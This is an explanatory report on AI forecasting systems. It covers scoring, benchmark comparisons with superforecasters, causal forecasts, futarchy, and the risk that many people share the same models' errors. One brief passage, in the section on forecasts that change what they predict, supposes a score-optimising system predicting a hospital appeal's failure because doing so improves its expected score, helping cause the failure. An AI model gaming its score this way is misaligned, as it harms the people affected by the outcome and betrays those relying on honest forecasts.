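1. The system breaks the question into smaller ones and searches for news and data on each.
2. It discards material that is out of date or irrelevant.
3. Several models, or several runs of one model, each estimate a probability.
4. The system combines the estimates, either by taking the median or by having another model compare the reasoning behind them.
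5. It adjusts the result if its past forecasts were too cautious or too confident.

For the third step, the forecasting website Metaculus publishes the instructions it gives its own test systems. The model must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the event could happen, and one way it could fail to happen. Metaculus also reminds the model that the world usually changes slowly.

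The adjustment in the last step often uses a formula called Platt scaling:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=a+b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the original probability, $q$ is the adjusted one, and developers choose $a$ and $b$ to fit past results. If $a=0$ and $b=1.5$, a forecast of 80% becomes 89%, which suits a system that has been too cautious. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, the method slightly improved its contestants' accuracy. Research seems to matter much more, since one system's error score became 3.6 times worse without web search.

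### Scoring one forecast

The usual error score is the Brier score. For a single yes-or-no question it is

$$(p-o)^2$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives the finance committee's tram line a 70% chance of opening on time. If it does, the score is $(0.7-1)^2=0.09$. If it doesn't, the score is $0.7^2=0.49$. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

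Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster gets the lowest expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes the chance is 70% and says so, her expected score is $0.7\times0.09+0.3\times0.49=0.21$. Saying 90% instead would raise it to 0.25.

A score on one forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because an event correctly given a 70% chance still fails to happen three times in ten. Scores on different questions are also hard to compare, because some questions, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow, are so easy that anyone can get a nearly perfect score.

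### Likely parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a contest that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusual accuracy. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half come from forecasting websites and prediction markets. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents suggests a probability of about 60%.

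*A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), which introduced the contest, found that expert humans beat the best language model. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that AI would catch up in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

AI seems to have caught up with the best human forecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from the British startup Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. These questions often involve one-off events, where AI has less of an advantage than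 on questions that depend on looking up data.

The institute reported a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The values for xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. The results so far don't establish a difference in accuracy between these systems and the superforecasters, but they don't prove that the two are equally accurate either.

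The comparison also relies on old human forecasts, which the superforecasters made in July 2024. The AI systems answered later questions, so the institute had to estimate how the superforecasters would have done on them. It acknowledges that these estimates become less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but doesn't appear to have published results by the start of December.

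Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the contest ended two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a financial interest in their reputation, but some of its criticisms are convincing. The superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. They normally discuss questions in teams, which have outperformed individuals in earlier research. Some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, also hardly test judgement. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions with known answers are mostly the shortest-term ones.

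Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on interest rate decisions by the US central bank. The AI system did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s in percentage terms. The bank did cut rates, but that one decision is poor evidence that the superforecasters had better judgement, because a 90% forecast would have scored only 0.01 worse.

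### Did anyone beat the market price?

ForecastBench gives entrants the market price for each market question, so an entrant can get a decent score just by copying the price. Good Judgment highlights one case in which GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), published under a pseudonym in August 2026, calculates that a forecaster who only copied market prices would score about 70.9 on the contest's 100-point scale, where guessing 50% every time scores 50. The superforecasters scored 75.6 on market questions and Cassi's system scored 76.6, so most of what looks like forecasting skill on this scale comes from the market. ForecastBench's own simple AI entrants scored 51.5 without the market prices and 68.1 with them, both lower than copying would have scored.

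Dominus then tested 527 entries against the market. Of these, 442 were clearly worse, and none was clearly better after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because, among hundreds of entries with no real advantage, a few will seem to have one by luck. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the market without the correction. Dominus argues that the uncorrected result is fair for those two because other people had singled them out beforehand.

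The test used the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and slightly more accurate than the price in the contestants' instructions. An entrant could therefore have improved on the price it saw and still failed. Even so, a group that can already look up a good market price may gain little from most of these systems. They should be more useful on the many questions that have no market, but this part of the contest doesn't measure their accuracy on those.

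### The Metaculus Cup and luck

People and AI systems also compete directly in the seasonal Metaculus Cup. In spring 2026, humans took the top two places and Preseen's system came third. The Hindustan Times reported that AI systems came first, second and fifth in the summer Cup, which ended in September. This was the first AI victory. Metaculus forecasters had earlier put the chance of an AI win that summer at 15%.

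A Cup has only about 50 questions, so luck has a large effect on the ranking. Partway through the summer contest, the Preseen system that had come third in spring was 40th. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning system, yet it beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Good forecasting systems may be cheap to build, or he may have been lucky, though luck is probably not the whole explanation because his system was also leading a separate AI-only contest.

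The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best either. A forecaster who works with Preseen and writes the newsletter Telling the Future calls such outcomes "exhibition results".

A more careful comparison by Metaculus pits a team of ten professional forecasters against the ten best AI systems on the same questions. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the AI systems to prevent copying. A negative score means that the AI team did worse:

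| Season | AI team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result, which Wilson (2026) published in December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, is far too close to show whether AI or humans were better. Humans still took the top four individual places. The result is probably the best evidence of near-parity, because both sides forecast at the same time and no one had to extrapolate from 2024. It doesn't support the claim that AI has overtaken the best human forecasters.

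### The election and the economy

Groups mostly want forecasts to help them choose between options. The tram committee may want to know how many shops will close if it builds the line, and how many if it doesn't. These are conditional forecasts, which estimate the chance of one event if another happens. But the committee needs a causal forecast, which estimates how much its choice would change the outcome.

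In another Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander explains the difference with an American election. Someone asks in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. A good forecaster might answer yes, because voters tend to punish the party in power for a bad economy, and a bad economy in 2026 may last into 2027. The Democrats would then win because the economy was bad, rather than make it bad by winning.

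This invented example shows how misleading the answer can be. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures, and in half of them the economy is weak before the election, which helps the Democrats win. A Democratic win itself cuts the chance of a weak economy afterwards by ten percentage points.

| Economy before the election | Democrats win | Weak economy afterwards | Republicans win | Weak economy afterwards |
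|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40 | 28 (70%) | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Strong | 10 | 1 (10%) | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| Total | 50 | 29 (58%) | 50 | 16 (32%) |

In this example, the correct conditional forecasts are 58% if the Democrats win and 32% if the Republicans win. A voter who took them as advice would vote Republican to protect the economy, but doing so would harm it.

To get the causal answer, a forecaster compares the parties under the same starting conditions and then averages over those conditions:

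$$P(\text{weak}\mid \mathrm{do}(D))=\sum_z P(\text{weak}\mid D,z)\,P(z)$$

Here $z$ is the economy before the election, and $\mathrm{do}(D)$ means that the Democrats win for reasons unrelated to $z$. The result is $0.5\times70\%+0.5\times10\%=40\%$ for the Democrats and 50% for the Republicans.

A real forecast would need to hold many more things fixed, such as wars and tariffs. Alexander suggests that AI systems could do this because they can work through far more combinations of conditions than people can. Ten yes-or-no conditions already give 1,024 combinations. The method would still fail if the system left out an important common cause. It would also fail if the system held fixed something the election itself changes, such as business confidence a month later, because that would remove part of the effect.

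FutureSearch found the same problem in its own field. Its *Introducing Decision Forecasts* reports that Claude Opus 5 put the chance of a billion-dollar AI disaster at 62% if the US paused training of the most advanced AI models, and 8% if it didn't. The model reasoned that only a great shock could get a pause through Congress, and that such a shock would probably come with a disaster. It did not predict that the pause itself would cause one.

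FutureSearch now tells its system to imagine advising someone in the room who is about to decide. It says this produces causal forecasts if four conditions hold: a specific person is deciding, that person supplies the context, the decision is soon, and it is hard to reverse. Its example is grants, which often meet these conditions. But it warns that a committee can break the first condition, because the forecaster starts thinking about why the members would agree. The method therefore doesn't cover many group decisions. FutureSearch has also judged the method mainly by whether the system's reasoning looks right, which is much weaker evidence than a record of correct forecasts.

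Such a record is hard to build, because we only see what happens after the choice that was made. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, avoid this problem by using Freeciv, a computer game about rival civilisations. They save a game, change one thing, such as a civilisation's government, and play both versions to see what difference the change makes. Their tests of such changes are only demonstrations so far, and forecasting success in a game with fixed rules may not carry over to politics.

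There is little evidence on ordinary conditional forecasts either. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on unconditional questions in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461* reports that the company Cassi disagrees, is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions.

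### Forecasts for the distant future

A city that builds a tram line needs to estimate how many people will use it in 30 years, but no AI forecaster has a 30-year record. Even the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, covers only about four months.

Games can give a rough idea of how accuracy declines with longer-range forecasts. In the Freeciv test, nine models' average Brier score rose from 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead, which is slightly worse than answering 50% every time. In a related analysis, a model forecast how much money each civilisation would have, including a low figure that it gave the real amount only a 10% chance of falling below. The model badly underestimated the uncertainty at the longest ranges, where the real amount fell below that figure about half the time.

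Forecasters can also be wrong about a whole subject for years. Alexander notes that both human and AI superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. They usually start from how often similar things have happened before, which works badly when a field is changing unusually fast. A group that asks about the effects of a new technology may get a forecast with the same weakness.

Alexander himself found the forecasts hard to accept. He asked two systems about the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, which his movement is spending a lot of money to bring about. They put it at 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the systems were probably not good at this kind of question. He may be right, but people could dismiss any unwelcome forecast this way unless they decide beforehand which questions they will trust a system on.

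### Selling forecasts and trading on them

Forecasts from a panel of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, while FutureSearch's AI forecasts cost a few dollars and take about ten minutes. AI can therefore inform many decisions that wouldn't have been worth the expense and delay of a human panel.

Hedge funds have been the quickest to buy AI forecasts, Hürriyet Daily News reports. The startup Mantic also advises a large American company on likely changes in regulation and has worked for the British government. These customers don't have to follow the forecasts, but a minister who ignores one may have to explain herself if it comes true. That gives officials a reason to follow a forecast even when they have good grounds to doubt it.

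AI systems can also influence people who have never consulted them, by trading in prediction markets. If a contract on the tram line costs 60 cents and an AI system estimates the chance at 70%, the system can buy it for an expected profit of 10 cents. Its purchases push the price up, so anyone who then looks up the market's forecast sees a number that partly reflects the AI system's estimate.

One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market, the sixth-best return in the market's history. FutureSearch's $100,000 portfolio there grew by 6% between June and September. Preseen's other founder expects AI systems to dominate these markets soon. Prices may become more accurate as a result, but if many traders use similar models, a price may combine fewer independent opinions than it seems to.

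### Futarchy: voting on goals and betting on policies

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed giving forecasts much more power, in a system he calls futarchy. Citizens or their representatives would vote on goals and how to measure them, and prediction markets would determine which policies are adopted.

For example, a city might vote to measure its success by a score from 0 to 100 that combines income, health and air quality. When someone proposes a tram line, traders buy and sell two contracts. Each pays $1 for every point of the city's score five years later, but one is valid only if the city builds the line and the other only if it doesn't. The market refunds all trades in the contract whose condition fails. If the first contract costs $62 and the second $58, the prices imply a higher score with the line, so the city builds it.

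The attraction is that voters keep control of the goals, while people who know about trams can make money by correcting a bad price. But few people want to research and bet on a local tram line. AI could solve this problem. Alexander expects hundreds of AI agents to bet on each question at almost no cost.

However, the two prices are conditional forecasts, so they can mislead in the same way as the election forecasts. Suppose traders think the city will probably build the line only if its finances are healthy. The first contract will then cost more even if the tram does no good. Basing the decision on the prices reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a high price may be a sign that other traders have good news about the city. A partial solution is to decide some proposals by lottery and count only the trades on those, but few residents would want their tram line decided by lottery.

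Futarchy also depends heavily on the choice of measure. If the city's score used average income, the market could approve a policy that made rich residents much richer and poor ones slightly poorer. Voters who disliked the policy couldn't reject it directly. They would have to change the measure, which would affect every later decision.

### Forecasts as AI opinions

AI companies mostly try to stop their models from giving opinions on controversial questions. Alexander thinks this wastes useful judgement, and suggests letting the models give forecasts instead. If a voter asked how to vote, the chatbot would describe what the country might look like under each candidate, perhaps with the chance of a recession, and she would decide which outcome she preferred.

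AI forecasters have an advantage over ordinary chatbot advice, because a company can show that its forecasting method has worked well on past questions. Voters also still make the value judgements themselves. When companies' systems disagree, Alexander suggests looking at a prediction market, since the more accurate systems should make money there at the expense of the others.

But the voter needs causal forecasts of what would happen under each candidate over the next four years, and the public record consists mainly of ordinary forecasts about the next few months. The choice of which outcomes to forecast can also steer her. A chatbot that forecast economic growth under each candidate, but not rents or hospital waiting times, could push her towards one candidate even if its numbers were accurate.

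### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can affect the event it predicts if people act on it. Suppose a hospital is raising money for a new ward, and donors give only if they expect the appeal to succeed. If a trusted AI system publishes a 90% chance of success, donors give, and the actual chance is 90%. If it publishes 10%, they don't give, and the actual chance is 10%.

Both forecasts are accurate, and both have the same expected Brier score:

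$$0.9\times(0.1)^2+0.1\times(0.9)^2=0.09$$

So the score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer either forecast, although its choice largely decides whether the hospital gets its ward. If optimism instead raised the real chance only to 60% and pessimism cut it to 5%, the accurate optimistic forecast would have an expected score of 0.24 and the accurate pessimistic one a better score of about 0.05. A system designed only to optimise its score would then do better by predicting failure, which would help cause it.

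A warning can also lead people to prevent the event it forecasts. If a forecast of a 90% chance of flooding persuades a town to build a barrier, and the barrier works, the forecast scores very badly even though it helped prevent the flood. Forecasters can partly avoid this by stating their assumptions, for example that the town takes no further action. A group can also withhold a forecast from the people whose behaviour it might change, though this makes the forecast harder for outsiders to check. The problem will probably grow as more people trust the same few systems, because each published forecast will then change more people's behaviour.

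### Who chooses the questions

Someone has to decide what to forecast. For the 2027 contest that Alexander runs with Metaculus, the public suggests questions and Metaculus selects about 35. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* asks for questions with an objective answer by the end of 2027. That rule suits a contest but excludes much of what groups care about. The committee can score a forecast of the tram's opening date, but not one of whether the line will make the neighbourhood a better place to live. If it considers only questions it can score, it may end up judging the tram mainly by whether it opens on time.

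Metaculus has a tool called Autocast that forecasts any question a user types in, according to Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*. Some systems also write their own questions, according to Mantic's co-founder Toby Shevlane. Such questions could alert a group to risks it hadn't thought of, but they also give the developers some influence over what the group worries about.

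Cheap forecasts also make it easy to keep asking until one gives a convenient answer. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) found that models' forecasting ability varied sharply with the subject and the framing of the question. An official who wanted the tram could pay $400 for forecasts on 50 versions of a question, at $8 each, and show the committee only the most favourable one.

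Publishing every question and forecast would prevent this. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is a good example. It shows forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch next to those of human experts, gives the AI systems' reasons, and keeps questions on the page after Metaculus has cancelled them. The committee could do the same, and let opponents of the tram add their own questions before anyone sees a forecast.

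## Shared errors: what happens when many people consult the same models

An AI forecaster can make every member of a group more accurate and still make the group's combined forecast worse, because members who consult the same model no longer make the independent errors that Condorcet's jury theorem assumes. The more strongly their errors correlate, the fewer independent judges the group is equivalent to.

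### How many judges a group is worth

Suppose $n$ judges are equally accurate, each judge's errors have variance $\sigma^2$, and any two judges' errors correlate at $r$. The variance of their average, which *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives for yes-or-no answers, is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr)$$

The average of $m$ independent judges would have a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

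$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

| Judges | Errors uncorrelated | $r=0.2$ | $r=0.77$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 1.3 |

The effective number of judges can't exceed $1/r$, however large the group is. At a correlation of 0.2 that limit is 5, so the first few judges help a lot, but adding another 900 makes little difference.

The formula describes only how much averaging reduces random error, so one excellent judge may still beat five mediocre ones. The formula also leaves out constant bias. If everyone overestimates by ten points, so does the average, whatever the correlation between their errors.

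### Three models on 568 questions

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) is concerned about "epistemic monoculture", in which people rely on AI systems that make the same errors, and people's judgements become more alike. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if everyone plants the same crop. An epistemic monoculture does harm only if the models make systematic errors, the errors are shared across models, and people adopt them.

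To find out whether models share errors, Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each model read the question and some background, without searching the web, and gave a probability. The model's error was that probability minus the outcome (1 or 0).

The errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, an average of 0.77. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by between 7 and 14 percentage points. By the formula, the three count as about 1.2 independent judges (Spiro's estimate is about 1.3), so asking all three is barely better than asking one.

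The models may have seen some of the answers in training. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models were right and more than 95% confident. Without those questions the correlation was 0.78, so obvious leaks don't explain the correlation. The filter would miss a question whose answer only one model had seen, and it probably removed some easy questions whose answers hadn't leaked.

A bigger problem is that forecasters' errors can correlate even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and two perfect forecasters both say so. If it happens, both have an error of −0.3, and if it doesn't, both have an error of 0.7. Their errors match exactly because both forecasts are compared with the same chance outcome.

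Spiro's figures allow a rough correction. The models' errors had an average variance of about 0.163, and a correlation of 0.77 means that about 0.125 of this was shared. The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions, which puts an approximate upper limit on how much of the error was luck. Taking that much luck out of both figures gives

$$\frac{0.125-0.084}{0.163-0.084}\approx 0.5$$

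The correlation between the models' avoidable errors was therefore probably between 0.5 and 0.77. Even at 0.5, three models count as only 1.5 independent judges. Spiro notes that human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but gives no figure for people answering these questions, which would have been a fairer comparison.

### Did ChatGPT change human forecasts?

Spiro next looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors. On 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the study compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved slightly towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But news arriving in those months could have moved the crowd towards the true outcome, and the models' forecasts often lay in that direction too. Spiro separated the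 two with a regression:

$$\Delta=\beta_0+\beta_1(o-p)+\beta_2(g-p)$$

Here $p$ is the crowd's earlier forecast, $\Delta$ is how far it moved, $o$ is the outcome and $g$ is the models' forecast. The coefficient $\beta_2$, which measures how much the crowd moved towards the models' forecast, was 0.023, with a p-value of 0.36. If the models' forecast was 40 points above the crowd's, the crowd moved about one extra point towards it, and chance could easily produce an effect of that size.

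The last part of the paper compares people's biases with the models' biases across five subjects. The correlation between them fell from 0.87 before ChatGPT's launch to −0.28 afterward, whereas it should have risen if people were copying models. Spiro suggests that the models had learned biases people already held, so consulting a model may confirm a mistake that a colleague would have challenged.

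That is plausible, but this evidence for it is thin. A correlation across five subjects is very unstable, and the fall could easily be chance (p = 0.92 in a test on shuffled data). Only eight of the later questions were about technology, so if one had resolved differently, the human bias on that subject would have changed by 12.5 points. The models' biases also seem to have been calculated from both periods together, and 199 of the 259 questions came from the earlier one. The models' biases and the earlier human biases were therefore mostly measured against the same outcomes, which would make them look alike even if neither had influenced the other.

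### Why the null result is weak evidence

The regression does not rule out an influence of AI on human forecasts. If the true effect were the size Spiro estimated, a study with 179 questions would detect it only 23% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for $\beta_2$ runs from −0.027 to 0.073. At the top of that range, a 40-point gap would move the crowd by about three points, which could matter to a committee with a fixed threshold.

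The timing is an even greater problem. GPT-4o didn't come out until 2024, so nobody could have consulted it in February 2023. The regression tests whether people moved towards the forecasts of later models, and the result is informative only if the early ChatGPT would have given similar forecasts. By then, few forecasters had had much time to make a habit of using ChatGPT.

Metaculus also combines forecasts by taking a median, with more weight on recent ones. A median hides copying by a minority. Suppose 100 people's forecasts are spread evenly from 20% to 60%, and ten of those people, chosen at random, switch to a model's forecast of 80%. The median rises only from 40% to about 42%, although a tenth of the group has given up its own judgement.

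Finally, Metaculus forecasters are unusually good. Their combined Brier score (lower is better) was about half that of the best model in the study, so they had little reason to defer to it. Other people may be less careful. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice nearly stopped participants from withholding answers when they were unsure, even though the advice was usually wrong. Paying them for accuracy only partly restored their caution.

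### Newer models

The correlation of 0.77 was measured among three old models working without search. Current systems are much more accurate, but their errors are not necessarily more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would have matched a third of the time. More accurate pairs of models made more similar errors, even when the two models came from different companies.

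These questions had known answers, so shared luck can't explain the agreement. Some wrong options may simply be tempting to everyone, including people.

Tests of models that grade or classify text also found shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten models, equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, but the correlation was higher among the most accurate models they tested.

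There is less evidence on forecasting. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) gave models the results of web research on 113 Metaculus questions from 2025. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made very similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and a model trained specifically for forecasting differed more. The researchers, who work at the forecasting startup Mantic, measured the similarity of the forecasts, not of their errors, so the study doesn't update Spiro's figure of 0.77. Together with the other tests, though, it suggests that better models and web search haven't solved the problem of shared errors.

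### Better individuals, worse crowds

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, studied how AI advice affects what they call unique human knowledge, meaning what people know that the AI doesn't. In their experiments, people with AI advice became more accurate individually, but their answers became more alike and they contributed less of this knowledge. The researchers then used the experimental data to simulate crowds, and the simulated crowds with AI advice did far worse than those without it.

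An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose each person alone is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, and an AI adviser is right 85% of the time. Each person copies the adviser on a random third of questions and ignores it on the rest. The table shows how often the majority is right:

| People voting | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 68% |
| 5 | 68% | 79% |
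| 25 | 85% | 87% |
| 101 | 98% | 85% |

Advice helps one person a lot and 25 people a little, but it makes a crowd of 101 much less accurate. When the adviser is wrong, each person has only a 40% chance of being right, so a large crowd is almost certain to be wrong.

*Managing AI Advice in Crowd Decision-Making* (Walzner, Fuegener and Gupta, 2022) reached the same conclusion with a theoretical model and proposed withholding more advice as the crowd grows. In an experiment on classifying images, this made the crowd more accurate. The method would be hard to apply to a public chatbot, which usually can't tell whether a user's decision affects only her or counts as one vote among many. Withholding advice also leaves individual users worse off, so they might ask another chatbot.

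### When the advisers all agree

Someone who gets the same answer from several chatbots will probably feel more confident in it. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the probability that $K$ independent advisers who all agree are right, if each is right with probability $p$:

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^K}$$

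Suppose five advisers, each right 70% of the time, all give the same answer to a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, the probability that the answer is right is 98.6%. If they always agree because they share a source, it is only 70%. The user sees five matching answers in both cases. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which people often treated correlated signals as if they were independent.

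Good independent advisers should disagree fairly often. If 20 such advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers will disagree with it in 61% of cases. If a panel splits much less often than its members' accuracy would predict, its members may be sharing errors, although easy questions also produce agreement.

### Deliberation among AI forecasters

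Discussion helps human forecasters partly because they learn from each other. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested whether it also helps AI forecasters, using 202 Metaculus questions. Three models forecast each question separately. Each then read the others' forecasts and reasons and could revise its own, and the group's forecast was the median. Some groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others contained three copies of one of them. The three models received either the same background information or a different part of it each.

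They measured accuracy by log loss, which is $-\ln$ of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.69.

| Group | Information | Before discussion | After discussion | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Same | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model | Same | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
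| Copies of one model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Groups of different models improved by about 4%, while groups of copies stayed the same or got slightly worse. This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because only one of the four changes is statistically significant, and it wouldn't be after a standard correction for running four tests. Even in its most precise comparison, the study could reliably detect only effects of 0.023 or more.

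A later study strengthens the evidence for this pattern. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google discuss questions in a simulated chat room. Discussion helped groups of different models estimate the number of disks in a jar and judge research papers, but it didn't help groups made up of copies of one model with either task.

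Mixed groups also forecast 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup. Their forecasts after discussion beat the average of their separate forecasts on 31 of the 44, and were about as accurate as prices on the prediction market Polymarket. That is impressive for models that couldn't search the web and whose training data ended months before the tournament. But favourites won 35 of the 44, so the questions were a limited test of forecasting skill.

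### Different models

The obvious way to reduce shared errors is to consult different models. Aitchison and colleagues tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts per question among their five models. The best combination used four of the models. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate on its own, but leaving it out lowered the score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because each could largely replace the other. The researchers chose and scored the best combination on the same 113 questions, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones.

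Adding less accurate models can also make the combined answer worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting provided no way to identify which one. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

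So a group that knows which model is best should probably use mainly that one, but often it won't know. In Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' study, Google's model alone beat the mixed group on the jar and the World Cup, but it was the weakest of the three at judging papers. Mixing models is a sensible precaution when a group has no record of how each performs on its kind of question.

A market with many suppliers doesn't guarantee variety either. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the employers had chosen independently.

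A person's errors may differ more from a model's than another model's errors would. Science of Intelligence's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that adding one AI model to a group of human diagnosticians, or one human to a group of models, substantially improved the group's diagnoses, because people and models tended to fail on different cases. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, let people trade alongside software agents in markets on whether scientific findings would hold up. The mixed markets did at least as well as agent-only markets in most fields, but not in marketing or education, and each field had only five findings.

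Both results depend on people contributing their own judgement. If the diagnosticians had all read the AI's answer first, they might have repeated its mistakes. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) warns that advice from several AI systems at once can increase the pressure to conform.

### Different information

A group can also give copies of one model different things to read. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three copies of GPT-5.4 mini on 375 Polymarket questions, each with up to 30 documents. Every copy received the most relevant half of the documents and its own share of the rest. The copies made forecasts, exchanged their reasons and forecast again. Their combined Brier score was 12 to 18% better than those of the strongest rival methods, and most of the benefit of discussion disappeared when every copy read the same documents.

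Li and colleagues also offer a proof that dividing the evidence among copies of a model reduces the correlation between their errors. If half the evidence is shared, and shared and private evidence cause equally large errors, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.5. Three copies would then count as 1.5 independent judges instead of one. But the proof assumes that all errors come from the evidence. If the model is wrong about how a central bank works, every copy will make the same mistake when interpreting the documents it is given.

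Schneider and Schramm found no clear extra benefit from dividing information among models. But in their study, more information didn't significantly improve the models' forecasts even before discussion, so the models had little of value to share.

The finance committee with the tram line could try a version of this without special software. One member could ask an AI system about the builders' record, another about comparable lines abroad, and a third about the supply of drivers. If all of them asked "Will the tram open on time?", they would probably get much the same sources and answer.

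### Forecasts recorded before consultation

The committee could also have members write down their own forecasts before anyone consults the AI. Suppose nine members estimate how many weeks late the line will open. Each is typically wrong by 20 weeks, and their errors correlate at 0.2, so their average is only as accurate as that of about 3.5 independent judges, and is typically wrong by about 11 weeks. An AI forecaster is typically wrong by 12 weeks. If all the members adopt its forecast, the committee's typical error is also 12 weeks. If the committee instead averages the AI's forecast with the members' original average, the typical error falls to about 8 weeks if the two have uncorrelated errors, or about 10 if their errors correlate at 0.5.

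The average would be the same if every member had seen the AI's forecast first and moved exactly halfway towards it. Recording forecasts helps because it lets the committee decide how much weight to give the AI. Otherwise the weight depends on how impressed the members are, and a persuasive answer could sway nearly all of them. The records also preserve the view of a member who knows something the AI doesn't, such as that the builders have just lost their chief engineer.

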